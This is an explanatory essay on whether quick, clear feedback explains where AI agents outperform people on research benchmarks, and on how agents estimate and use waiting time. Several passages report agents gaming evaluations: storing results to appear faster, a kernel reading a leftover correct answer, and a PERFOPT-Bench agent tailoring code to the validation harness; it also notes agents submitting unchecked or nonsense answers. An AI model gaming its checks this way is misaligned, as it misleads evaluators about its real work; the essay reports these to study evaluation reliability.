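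Splitting the budget can help because agents of that period often got stuck. METR found that DeepSeek-R1 was bad at recovering from its own mistakes and thought it would probably have done better by starting over. METR also saw DeepSeek-V3 repeat the same failed action many times. An agent that is stuck like this loses little by starting a fresh run. The best way to divide the budget depends on how soon an agent stops making progress, which can favor short runs, and on how long its trials take, which can favor long ones.

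Very large values of *k* are practical when trials are quick. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, an agent wrote GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, for tasks from a different benchmark, KernelBench. With most models, the agent made 300 attempts at each problem, eight at a time. Whenever an attempt finished, the agent started the next from the original code or one of its earlier solutions, chosen based on how fast each one ran.

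The solutions were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts. Running the kernels accounted for 27% of the cost with GPT-4o and 2.5% with o1, so most of the money was spent on generating text. If each attempt had needed an hour of training instead, 300 attempts run eight at a time would have taken about 38 hours per problem.

Keeping the highest score from several runs also favors lucky runs. METR left the scaling-law task out of its best-of-k evaluations because models often did well by guessing good numbers without trying others. Since the score depends on a prediction, each additional run gives the model another chance to guess well. METR's DeepSeek reports therefore describe RE-Bench as having six tasks.

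Cheating raises a similar problem, because a single false result can determine a best-of-300 score but would have little effect on an average. METR has seen models store results in advance to make their code appear faster than it is, so it reviewed some of the DeepSeek runs by hand and found no cases of this. In the kernel study, it discarded one solution that was far too fast and had probably picked up the correct answer left in memory.

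### People and agents at 2, 8 and 32 hours

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* summarises the original RE-Bench comparison from 2024. With a two-hour budget, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents used o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now outdated, so these results don't show how current agents would perform.

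METR asked each person for a single eight-hour run and simulated longer budgets with best-of-k, taking the better of two people's runs for 16 hours and the best of four people's for 32. METR warns that this may not show what people could do with more time. Four separate runs waste time because each person has to read the task and find the obvious improvements again. They also can't include a job longer than eight hours, which is one of the main things a person with 32 hours could try. On the other hand, picking the best of four runs helps the human score because it counts only the result of whoever was most skilled or lucky.

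The trial-count formula can't explain why humans caught up between two hours and eight. *N* is proportional to *B*, so an agent that runs 14 times as many trials as a person in two hours also runs 14 times as many in eight. The person must have gained more from the additional hours in some other way. People's later trials may have built on their earlier ones while the agents kept starting afresh. The time people spend understanding a task before their first trial could also explain the difference. If that takes an hour, it uses half of a two-hour budget but an eighth of an eight-hour one.

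The DeepSeek models did worse than the leading models of 2024 when METR tested them in early 2025. With eight hours per task, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as a human expert at the 24th percentile given the same time. With 16 hours, METR put DeepSeek-R1 at about the 28th percentile. Each model needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one, so a larger time budget is an inefficient way to make up for an agent's poor trials.

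METR published short evaluations of stronger models that April. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "impressive AI R&D capabilities on a subset of RE-Bench". Its result for o3 covered only five tasks. A participant in the forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advised against reading much into o3's low score because the sample was so small. With five tasks, a single task can change the average score by up to a fifth of the scale.

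### An eight-hour rating for every task

METR also uses RE-Bench to calculate time horizons, rating every task at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues count an agent's run as a success if its score reaches the mean of the human runs on the same task that lasted between seven and nine hours.

Under this definition, if human scores are spread evenly around the mean, about half of the people who work for eight hours will pass. An agent that passes half the time has then matched what a typical expert does in a working day, which is what an eight-hour horizon is supposed to mean.

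But the rating doesn't show how much of a task is waiting. The kernel task and the restricted-architecture task both count as eight hours, although the kernel task may be almost entirely thinking and coding, while the restricted-architecture task may include hours of training. An agent that always passed the first and never passed the second would have a 50% success rate on these two eight-hour tasks.

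The pass mark has changed between evaluations, too. For DeepSeek-V3, METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a success on every task, although the average human run on RE-Bench scored only 0.64. METR acknowledged that 0.8 was probably too high for some tasks and too low for others. A month later, for DeepSeek-R1, it set a separate mark for each task. It also replaced the RE-Bench human times with estimates, because it had collected the original times so differently from its other baselines.

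Kwa and colleagues (2025) report the following success rates on RE-Bench. The predicted rates come from applying METR's formula, with β = 1, to each agent's overall horizon.

| Agent | Overall 50% horizon | Predicted success on an eight-hour task | Success on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 6% | 11% |
| o1 | 39 min | 8% | 7% |
| o3 | 110 min | 19% | 40% |

They also give 27% for o4-mini and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These values are all from 2025, and METR has since measured much longer horizons.

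The 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems at odds with METR's praise of the model. This may be partly because a pass mark gives no credit for partial progress. An agent that scores just below the human mean on every task has a success rate of zero. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They think this method gets more information from the RE-Bench tasks but overstates what recent models can do, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time.

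METR also allowed the human baseliners to use AI tools on RE-Bench, but not on HCAST, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores. Higher human scores raise the pass mark, so agents succeed less often. The effect could vary with feedback latency, since an AI assistant can speed up a person's coding but not the training run. If it halved the person's working time per trial from 30 minutes to 15, the number of trials that fit in eight hours would double from 16 to 32 with six-second training runs, but rise only from 5.3 to 6.4 with 60-minute runs.

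RE-Bench supplies seven of the 170 tasks, about 4%, but has more influence on the horizon than that share because METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar ones. A task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*. The 97 HCAST tasks fall into 46 families and the 66 SWAA tasks into five. If each RE-Bench task counts as its own family, as in METR's DeepSeek reports, the seven together carry at least 7.6% of the total weight. This share is still small, which is consistent with the finding that removing the RE-Bench tasks changes the results little.

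The success rates rest on few observations. With seven tasks and about eight runs on each, an agent has around 56 attempts, and a task it always passes adds 14 percentage points to its average. o3's 40% could mean that it passed every task about two times in five, or that it nearly always passed three tasks and failed the other four. In the second case, the average would not show which kinds of task it could handle.

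## Whether fast scoring explains where agents do best

It is plausible that AI agents do best where they learn their score almost at once. The 40% for o3 would fit this idea if it passed the RE-Bench tasks with short trials and failed those with long ones. Several striking results fit it too. Agents have made some programs run many times faster, and timing a program often takes only seconds. But tasks of this kind also tend to have automatic, precise scores that match the goal fairly well, and these features might help agents more than the speed does.

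### Four properties of feedback

Besides speed, a score can have three properties that might help an agent. It is automatic if a program can compute it without human judgement. It is valid if raising it brings the agent closer to the real goal. It has low noise if repeating a trial gives nearly the same score. A score can have some of these properties without the others.

| Task and score | Quick | Automatic | Valid | Low noise |
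|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a GPU kernel, scored by its running time | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Train a language model for a week, scored by its loss on unseen text | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Fix a bug, scored by a set of tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Write a poker program, scored by its winnings from one hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewrite a paragraph, scored by an editor at the next desk | Yes | No | Yes | No |

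A clear score here means one that is automatic, valid and low in noise. The kernel and the week-long training run both have clear scores, so their feedback differs mainly in how long it takes. The bug fix is quick to score, like the kernel, but its score is not fully valid, because a fix can pass every test and still be code that nobody wants to maintain.

Latency makes noise more expensive. Suppose two training recipes differ in true quality by δ, and the scores from repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of *s*. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs

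n = 8s² / δ²

runs of each recipe. If *s* equals δ, that means eight runs of each, or 16 in total. One after another, they take 96 seconds if a run lasts six seconds and 16 hours if it lasts an hour.

### How feedback could help agents

Quick feedback allows more trials, as the trial-count formula for RE-Bench shows, and the agent can use each result to plan the next trial.

Selection, as in best-of-k, can help even an agent that learns nothing between trials. Suppose that the true quality of its candidate solutions follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that the errors in the score follow a bell curve too, and that score and quality have a correlation of ρ. If the agent picks the highest-scoring of *k* candidates, its choice will on average beat a typical candidate by

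gain = ρ · m(k) · σ

where m(k) is the average height of the best of *k* random draws, in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 1.4 for eight draws and 2.9 for 300. With a perfect score (ρ = 1) and 300 trials, the agent gains 2.9σ. If slow evaluations leave time for only eight trials, the gain falls to 1.4σ. If the agent keeps its 300 trials but the correlation is only 0.5, the gain is again about 1.4σ. In this example, slow feedback and unclear feedback do the same damage, and the final results alone would not reveal which of them the agent had faced.

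Selection also works when the trials run in parallel, so extra machines could make up for slow evaluations.

Quick feedback also means that mistakes waste little time. Kwa and colleagues describe a task in which agents had a local file explaining how to use a programming interface. Even agents that succeeded typically began by guessing, and read the file only after an error. A wrong guess like this wastes seconds, but if it wasted an hour, reading the file first would be a much better policy.

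Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of producing a working solution on each trial and a person has a 50% chance, so the agent needs four trials on average and the person needs two. The agent works for 2 minutes per trial and the person for 30. The agent will finish sooner on average if evaluating each trial takes less than 26 minutes. If each evaluation takes 60 minutes, the agent takes an average of 4 hours 8 minutes and the person takes 3 hours.

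Training before the evaluation could also explain the pattern. In reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, a model attempts each task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. In his later post for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for this training. He thinks this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, because the builder would have to make more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

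Latency also matters because it makes training more expensive. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, argues that benchmark tasks are nearly always "cheap to run and score", which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. For example, 100,000 graded attempts take 167 hours of machine time at six seconds each, and 100,000 hours at an hour each. Developers would probably train much less on the slower task, even if its score were just as clear.

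These mechanisms lead to different predictions if someone changes a task's latency but keeps its score equally clear. The table assumes a fixed time budget.

| Mechanism | A quick task becomes slow | A slow task becomes quick |
|---|---|---|
| More trials | The agent loses the gains it made in later trials | The agent keeps improving for longer |
| Selection among candidates | The score falls, unless candidates can run in parallel | The score rises with the number of candidates |
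| Cheap correction of errors | The score falls most where mistakes appear only in the final result | The score rises most on those same tasks |
| Training on graded tasks | The agent's first attempt is as good as before | The agent's first attempt is as weak as before |

If the agent has a fixed number of trials and unlimited time, none of the four predicts that a longer wait will lower its score.

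### Results on speeding up code

METR's February 2025 kernel study gives some idea of what many quick trials can achieve. The original KernelBench results came from a very simple agent set-up that cost less than $1 per problem, and the best of them averaged a speed-up of 1.05x. METR ran three of the original models through its own agent, with 300 attempts per problem (40 for o1, which cost more). Taking the fastest correct kernel for each problem, it reached 1.81x. With all the models it tested, including the newer o3-mini, it reached 2.01x. These averages are geometric means, and a problem counts as 1x if no attempt beat the original code.

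Timing a kernel should take about the same time in both studies, so latency is unlikely to explain the jump from 1.05x to 1.81x. METR mainly credits its agent software and its work on the prompts. Speed-ups also rose with the number of attempts, following a power law, as one would expect if extra trials or selection were helping. The study can't separate those two effects, because the agent built new attempts on earlier ones it had chosen for their speed.

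Training seems to have helped as well. METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions to the benchmark's first three levels, then tested it on a new level of 14 harder problems. The fine-tuning closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. The fine-tuned model could draw on the results of thousands of earlier quick trials without running them again. But 14 problems are a small sample, and METR warns against relying on the exact result.

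Quick, exact timing was not enough for agents to do the hardest kernel work. METR's agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel for the attention step in language models, to new constraints, and METR says none of their kernels were as novel or sophisticated as the best open-source ones. It attributes these shortcomings to limits on how much text the models could write and to how the agent managed its context. KernelBench also has no human results for comparison, and its starting programs are unoptimised, so METR's study doesn't show that agents beat people where feedback is quick.

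Even in this domain, METR had to make the score clearer. It changed the timing method to get more reliable measurements, and it removed 45 of the 250 problems in the first three levels because the original benchmark's feedback on them was quick but not valid. In some of them, the output hardly depended on the input, so an agent could have passed by storing an answer. Others had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors would have hidden real mistakes.

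*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a wider range of performance work. Each of its 12 tasks starts with a correct but deliberately slow program, with flaws such as poor compiler settings, wasteful memory use or missing parallelism. The agent has to find the cause, change the code and measure the gain. Cui and colleagues compared seven combinations of a language model and a coding framework, the software through which the model reads files and runs commands. After running hidden correctness tests, they scored each combination by dividing the original running time by the new one.

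The model GLM-5.1 in the OpenCode framework had the highest average speed-up, a geometric mean of 9.9x over the ten of 12 tasks on which it had a valid result. It did not come first on any task. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2x in OpenCode and 7.8x in Codex on the 11 tasks it completed in both frameworks. The tasks and their evaluations were the same, so latency probably doesn't explain the difference. However, each figure comes from a single run per task, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

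Cui and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which a new session continued from a written summary of an earlier one that had stopped. The results suggested that the new session could find further speed-ups. The first session had therefore missed improvements even though it could measure its work quickly, which points to a limit other than latency. Fast feedback also does little for an agent that doesn't use it. When Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, they found that in half of them the agent had given up mid-task and submitted nonsense, or had submitted an answer without checking it.

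Some of the raw speedups in *PERFOPT-Bench* were far larger than any Cui and colleagues could verify. In one case, the agent had studied how the validation program ran the code, then rewritten the code to suit those conditions, so it ran very fast under test but no faster in general. Cui and colleagues discarded results like this and repeated the affected tasks with stricter rules. Each additional quick trial against an imperfect score gives an agent another chance to find a flaw in that score.

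### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, provides the human comparison that METR's kernel study lacks. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

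Each halving of the running time doubles the speed-up, so Opus 4's 3x is about 1.6 halvings, slightly short of the two halvings (4x) a person could achieve in a working day. Mythos Preview's 52x is about 5.7. Opus 4 had the same task and the same kind of score as Mythos Preview, so the feedback alone did not put it ahead of people. The later lead must have come from changes in the models or in how Anthropic ran them. Mythos Preview may have run more trials, made better use of each one, or known more about fast training code from the start. The published averages don't show which of these happened.

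As on RE-Bench's two speed-up tasks, making the code faster also shortens the agent's wait for each test. If the starting code took ten minutes to run, code 52 times as fast would take about 12 seconds, so the agent could test later ideas far more often than early ones. This may be one reason large speed-ups come more easily to an agent that has already found some.

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that in METR's tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training only 1 to 1.5% faster on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest into which people had already put an estimated $250,000 of effort.

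A better test of the role of latency would compare agents with people on tasks whose trials differ in length. The research suite in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes some candidates. It covers time-series forecasting, a compiler task and training a simulated four-legged robot with reinforcement learning, as well as kernels and language-model training. If agents' lead over people shrank steadily as trials got longer, that would support the hypothesis, although these tasks also differ in many ways besides latency.

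Anthropic has also tested models on decisions for which they get no feedback. It chose 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

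A model has only one attempt at each of these decisions, so quick trials can't explain the improvement. The result is weaker evidence about whether models have better judgement than people, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

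### Domains with little or no feedback

Models do well in mathematics contests, even though nobody tells them whether an answer is right before they submit it. This suggests that quick trials are not the main reason for agents' success. METR estimated in July 2025 that the leading models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on contest mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, about the same as on METR's own tasks. The strong mathematics results could come from training on automatically graded problems, since mathematics answers are easy to grade, but not from more trials during the test.

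Visual computer use is a counterexample of the opposite kind. The agent sees the screen change almost immediately after it clicks or types, and the benchmarks are scored automatically. Yet METR estimated time horizons in this domain to be 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of these benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem that fast feedback does little to fix.

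METR's estimates for other domains are rougher than those for its own suite, because it often had to estimate human times and had only overall scores for the models. The estimates are also more than a year old. The gaps between domains are probably too large for estimation errors to explain.

### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues studied unclear feedback in a wider analysis of "messiness". They suspected that real work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length, so they listed 16 properties that might make it harder and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every property it had. Tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above eight. They estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between nine and 15.

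They then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate they predicted from its length. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² = 0.25). If this linear trend held, a task with a messiness score of 8 would have a success rate 39 percentage points below that of a task of the same length with average messiness. The trend can't continue much further, because at a score of 15 the gap would be 96 percentage points, which is more than most tasks' success rates.

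Three of the 16 properties correspond roughly to parts of a clear score. The first is whether the task gives the agent a way to check its answer or score before submitting. The second is whether an agent could satisfy the stated conditions with something useless in practice, such as a language model that takes a minute to write each token. The third is whether it is hard to tell if the agent's actions caused an effect, for example on a computing system that sometimes slows down by itself.

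None of the properties measures latency. The closest is "resource limited", which applies only when a scarce resource, such as a fixed number of queries to a checking program, matters more to success than the ordinary limits on time, tokens and cost. A task with a six-hour training run and one with a six-second timing test could therefore get the same messiness score. Kwa and colleagues also added the 16 properties into one score, so the fall of eight points per property is an average and may not apply to unclear feedback.

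Their reading of individual runs gives more direct evidence about feedback. They report that agents often couldn't tell whether a solution was correct when they had no tests or other easy way to check it. Two of the hardest tasks for their length were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", in which the agent has to work out a hidden function and each probe is costly. This gives some support to the idea that agents depend on having many trials. But a long wait for a free probe might affect agents differently from a costly probe, especially if they could do other useful work in the meantime.

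Kwa and colleagues caution that their choice of properties was partly biased against current models. They picked properties they thought would affect agents' performance, and expected all of them to make tasks harder. The relationship may therefore look stronger than it is, and it may not apply as well to much older or newer models. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and there were very few short, messy ones.

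Messiness did not seem to slow progress. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the less messy half. If agents depended entirely on clear feedback, the messier half would probably have fallen further behind.

Guessing how changing one property of a task will affect agents is also risky. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the relevant report's name from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the instructions, which differed slightly from the report's real name, and guessed when it found nothing. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

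### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Automatic scoring may be fast because it leaves out things that take a person time to judge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested this on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve an issue. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the developers' tests on 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) and found that none was ready to merge.

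Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the original work had taken. These are rough judgements by METR's staff, and projects of this size have unusually high standards.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes by running tests. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also had them judge human changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' success rate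 was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when automatic tests did.

Latency can't have caused this gap, even though tests are much faster than reviewers. The models had one attempt and submitted it before any tests were run or maintainers reviewed it. The agent in the 2025 study never saw the tests either. Neither agent could have used the automatic score to improve its work, so the gap mostly comes from the score's validity. Tests measure whether the code behaves correctly, while maintainers also care about readability and the project's conventions.

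Training may have widened the gap. METR suggested in 2025 that reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks might make models better at work that a program can score than at work it can't. Neither study tests this, because a person who aimed only to pass the tests might also write code that maintainers reject. METR doesn't see the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. It expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems, and points out that human developers can usually revise their work after a review.

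The 2026 study also found that agents' success rate with maintainers was rising more slowly than their success rate on the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). These estimates are too uncertain to show that agents are improving faster on automatically scored work.

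### Changing only the delay

None of these studies varies latency alone, so they don't separate its effect from that of a clear score. The evidence that clarity matters is fairly good. The evidence on latency includes strong results on quick tasks and sound reasons to expect fewer trials on slow ones, but no measurement of how much worse an agent performs when the same score arrives later.

An evaluator could measure this with an existing kernel task. The software would time each kernel as usual but return the result immediately, after ten minutes or after an hour. One group of agents would have eight hours, and another would have exactly eight trials and no time limit. If the delay lowered scores only in the eight-hour group, the likely cause would be that those agents ran fewer trials. If it lowered scores in both groups, the agents would also be handling the wait badly, for example by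 giving up or losing track of their plan. People would have to do the task under the same delays, because the hypothesis is about where agents do best compared with people, and slower feedback could hurt people too.

The reverse experiment would speed up a slow task. An evaluator could train models with several hundred combinations of settings in advance, store the scores, and give the agent the stored score as soon as it chose a combination. The simulator that Pakhomov and colleagues built for *ComputeWise* already replays recorded training runs, though at their original pace. If agents still did poorly with instant scores, slow feedback during the task would be an unlikely explanation, and a lack of training on such tasks would be a more likely one.

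## How agents estimate and use waiting time

An agent needs the same skills as a human researcher to manage a long run. Before the researcher in the earlier example starts her seven-hour training run, she estimates how long it will take and decides whether the result is worth the wait. She may train for a few minutes first to confirm that the script works. During the run she writes her analysis code, checks the log now and then, and stops the job if it is failing. If an agent's job hangs in the first minute and the agent doesn't check it until the seven hours are up, it has to start again, and the result takes 14 hours.

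### What a model can know about elapsed time

A language model has no clock. It gets information about elapsed time only when its scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop with its tools, adds that information to the model's input. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model has information from its training data about how long tasks take people, and its instructions may include the current time, but it has no access to its own generation speed or to how long it has been generating. In the paper's example, the same 200 tokens of code take four seconds to generate on a data-centre GPU and 20 seconds on a consumer one.

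Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, measured how much agents rely on time cues. They tested three agents: the model Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. After each agent had finished 23 tasks, they asked it how long each one had taken. With the full transcript to read, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other cues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of the other two rose to about 2.6. Short exam questions account for much of this, and without them the factors are between 1.4 and 2.0. (The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' private reasoning, so the missing timestamps may not explain the whole change.)

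An agent with a clock can still lose track of time if it doesn't check it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time, then paced itself from that first reading and answered after 15 minutes. If a training job crashed while an agent was thinking for ten minutes without a break, the agent would not know until it finished thinking.

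### Three ways to run a long job

The simplest scaffold runs a command and returns the output when the command ends. The model uses no tokens while it waits, so a seven-hour job takes a single turn, but the agent can't read the log or do other work during that time. A timeout limits the time lost if the job hangs. When it expires, the scaffold kills the command and returns control to the agent. If the timeout is too short, the scaffold kills a job that was running properly, and any progress the script has not saved is lost.

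A scaffold can instead start the job in the background and return at once. The agent then polls the job: it asks for the status and the last lines of the log, sleeps for a while, and asks again. At every check, the model reads its whole context again, meaning its instructions and the conversation so far. If the context is 100,000 tokens long, checking every five minutes for seven hours takes 84 turns and 8.4 million input tokens. That is more than the 8 million or so that David Rein described as METR's limit, if METR counts text that the model re-reads. (Companies usually charge less for re-read text, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.)

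A scheduler avoids most of these turns. The agent starts the job, specifies when to resume, and stops. The scaffold resumes it when the job ends or when another condition is met, such as 20 minutes without a new log line. Zhou and colleagues built a system that works much like this. However, somebody has to think of the right conditions. A job that hangs never ends, so an agent set to resume only when the job ends would stay idle until its budget ran out.

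The table compares these methods for a seven-hour job and a context of 100,000 tokens. In the last column, the job hangs after one hour, and an agent that polls notices once the log has had no new entries for at least 20 minutes. The figures are illustrative.

| Method | Input tokens | Average delay after the job ends | Time lost if the job hangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking command, ten-hour timeout | 0.1 million | None | 9 hours |
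| Check every minute | 42 million | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Check every five minutes | 8.4 million | 2.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Check every hour | 0.7 million | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Wake when the job ends | 0.1 million | None | The rest of the budget |
| Wake when the job ends or the log is silent for 20 minutes | 0.1 million | None | 20 minutes |

If an agent has to poll, the best interval depends on the cost of a check and the cost of idle hardware. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *d* the cost of an hour's delay, *T* the length of the job and *i* the interval between checks. The agent makes *T*/*i* checks and notices the end of the job *i*/2 late on average, so

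cost = cT/i + di/2

which is lowest when

i = √(2cT/d)

Suppose a check costs 2.5 cents and a GPU costs $2 an hour. For a seven-hour job, the agent should check about every 25 minutes on one GPU and every nine minutes on eight. If the job is four times as long, the interval should double.

### Forecasts of running time

An agent needs to forecast how long a job will take so that it can choose a timeout or a waking time and decide whether the job can finish before the budget runs out. For a training job, it can time some of the steps and extrapolate. If 200 steps take two minutes, 42,000 steps will take seven hours. Researchers have mostly tested whether an agent can predict from a description how long an entire task will take it, which is harder.

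Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to software projects and automated research. They asked each agent to forecast how many minutes a task would take, then gave it the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Average forecast relative to running time |
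|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6x | 1.3x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9x | 1.4x |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8x | About 3x |

The typical error counts forecasts of twice and half the true time as equally wrong. Fable and Astra made large errors in both directions, which partly cancel out in the last column. Sol consistently guessed too high. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

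An earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows how an agent can look well calibrated by accident. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted about 90 minutes for most tasks. Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average, so 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 worked for 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close.

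To separate a constant bias from a failure to tell long tasks from short ones, they fitted

log T̂ = α + β log T

where T̂ is the forecast and *T* the actual running time. If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to running times, and if it is 0 they don't respond to them at all. Opus 4.8 had a β of 0.24, which means that a task ten times as long got a forecast only 1.7 times as long. GPT-5.5 had a β of 0.19. In the 222-task study, the three newer agents had values between 0.89 and 1.12, so their forecasts did follow the length of the task. The models and tasks both changed between the two studies, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

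In another ProgramBench study, Claude Opus 5 and Sol made some forecasts after reading the documentation and trying out the program. This extra information did not make either model consistently more accurate, and Sol predicted longer times with it.

Scheduling sometimes requires only knowing which of two jobs is shorter. Garikaparthi tested this with older models on pairs of short writing, coding and reasoning tasks, chosen so that simple rules of thumb would fail. The models picked the longer task 46% to 58% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. On 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder took less time, GPT-5 was right only twice. But many of these tasks differed by a second or less, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can tell a ten-minute job from a ten-hour one.

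Errors of the size in the table would matter for long jobs. If an agent with four hours left overestimates running times by a factor of three, it will turn down any job longer than 80 minutes. If it underestimates by the same factor, it will start jobs that need up to 12 hours. Overestimation could be one reason for the unspent budgets in the six-day research trials in the next section, but an agent may also stop because it has run out of ideas. Neither study asked agents to predict the length of a training job, and an agent that timed a few steps first would probably make much smaller errors than those in the table.

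### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours. Although Astra was bad at predicting how long it would take, it stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. When the requested time for a given task was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed.

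Agents that fill the available time may spend some of it waiting unnecessarily. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished a practical task on time. They counted an agent as working if its result changed during the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was still running. By this rule, Astra was working in 11 runs. In 24 others it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and called a sleep command until the time was up. An agent waiting for a training run may issue the same command, so a record of wall-clock time doesn't show whether the wait was necessary.

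Sleeping may have lowered Astra's scores only slightly. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent got the same score with the longest request as with the shortest.

### Asynchronous jobs in ResearchGym

None of those tests focuses on managing experiments, but Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) come closer in *ResearchGym*. They took the code from five machine learning papers published in 2025, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to invent one that would beat the remaining baselines. Their main agent used GPT-5 and had 12 hours and $10 of model use per run, on a single GPU. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had 24 hours and $20.

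The instructions included a warning that program running time counted towards the limit, and the scaffold reported the elapsed time after every five actions. These reports become less frequent when actions take longer, which is when they are most useful. If each action were a one-hour training run, an agent would get one report every five hours.

The GPT-5 agent beat the baselines in one of 15 runs. It first attempted the main part of a task after 99 minutes on average, and made about eight attempts at it. That work cost $4.31 of the $10 budget, and the researchers think the agents left money unspent because training took up so much of their time. But time was not the only limit, since scores stopped improving after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

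In early tests, agents started scripts that ran for hours and then could not monitor or stop them. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore built a tool that could start, check and cancel background jobs and set sleep timers. They then ran the agent with a version of the scaffold meant to help it manage several experiments at once. The agent did worse than in the ordinary runs. Its main scores averaged 13% of what the papers' own methods scored, compared with 39% in the ordinary runs, and it completed 11% of the sub-tasks instead of 26.5%. These seem to be single runs on each task, and results varied so much from run to run that the size of the drop is uncertain.

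On a reinforcement learning task, the agent launched three jobs in parallel. Their logs stayed empty, so it concluded that they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. It scored zero. On an image-retrieval task, the agent saw an error message, kept polling for another 22 messages without investigating, and then saw the same error again.

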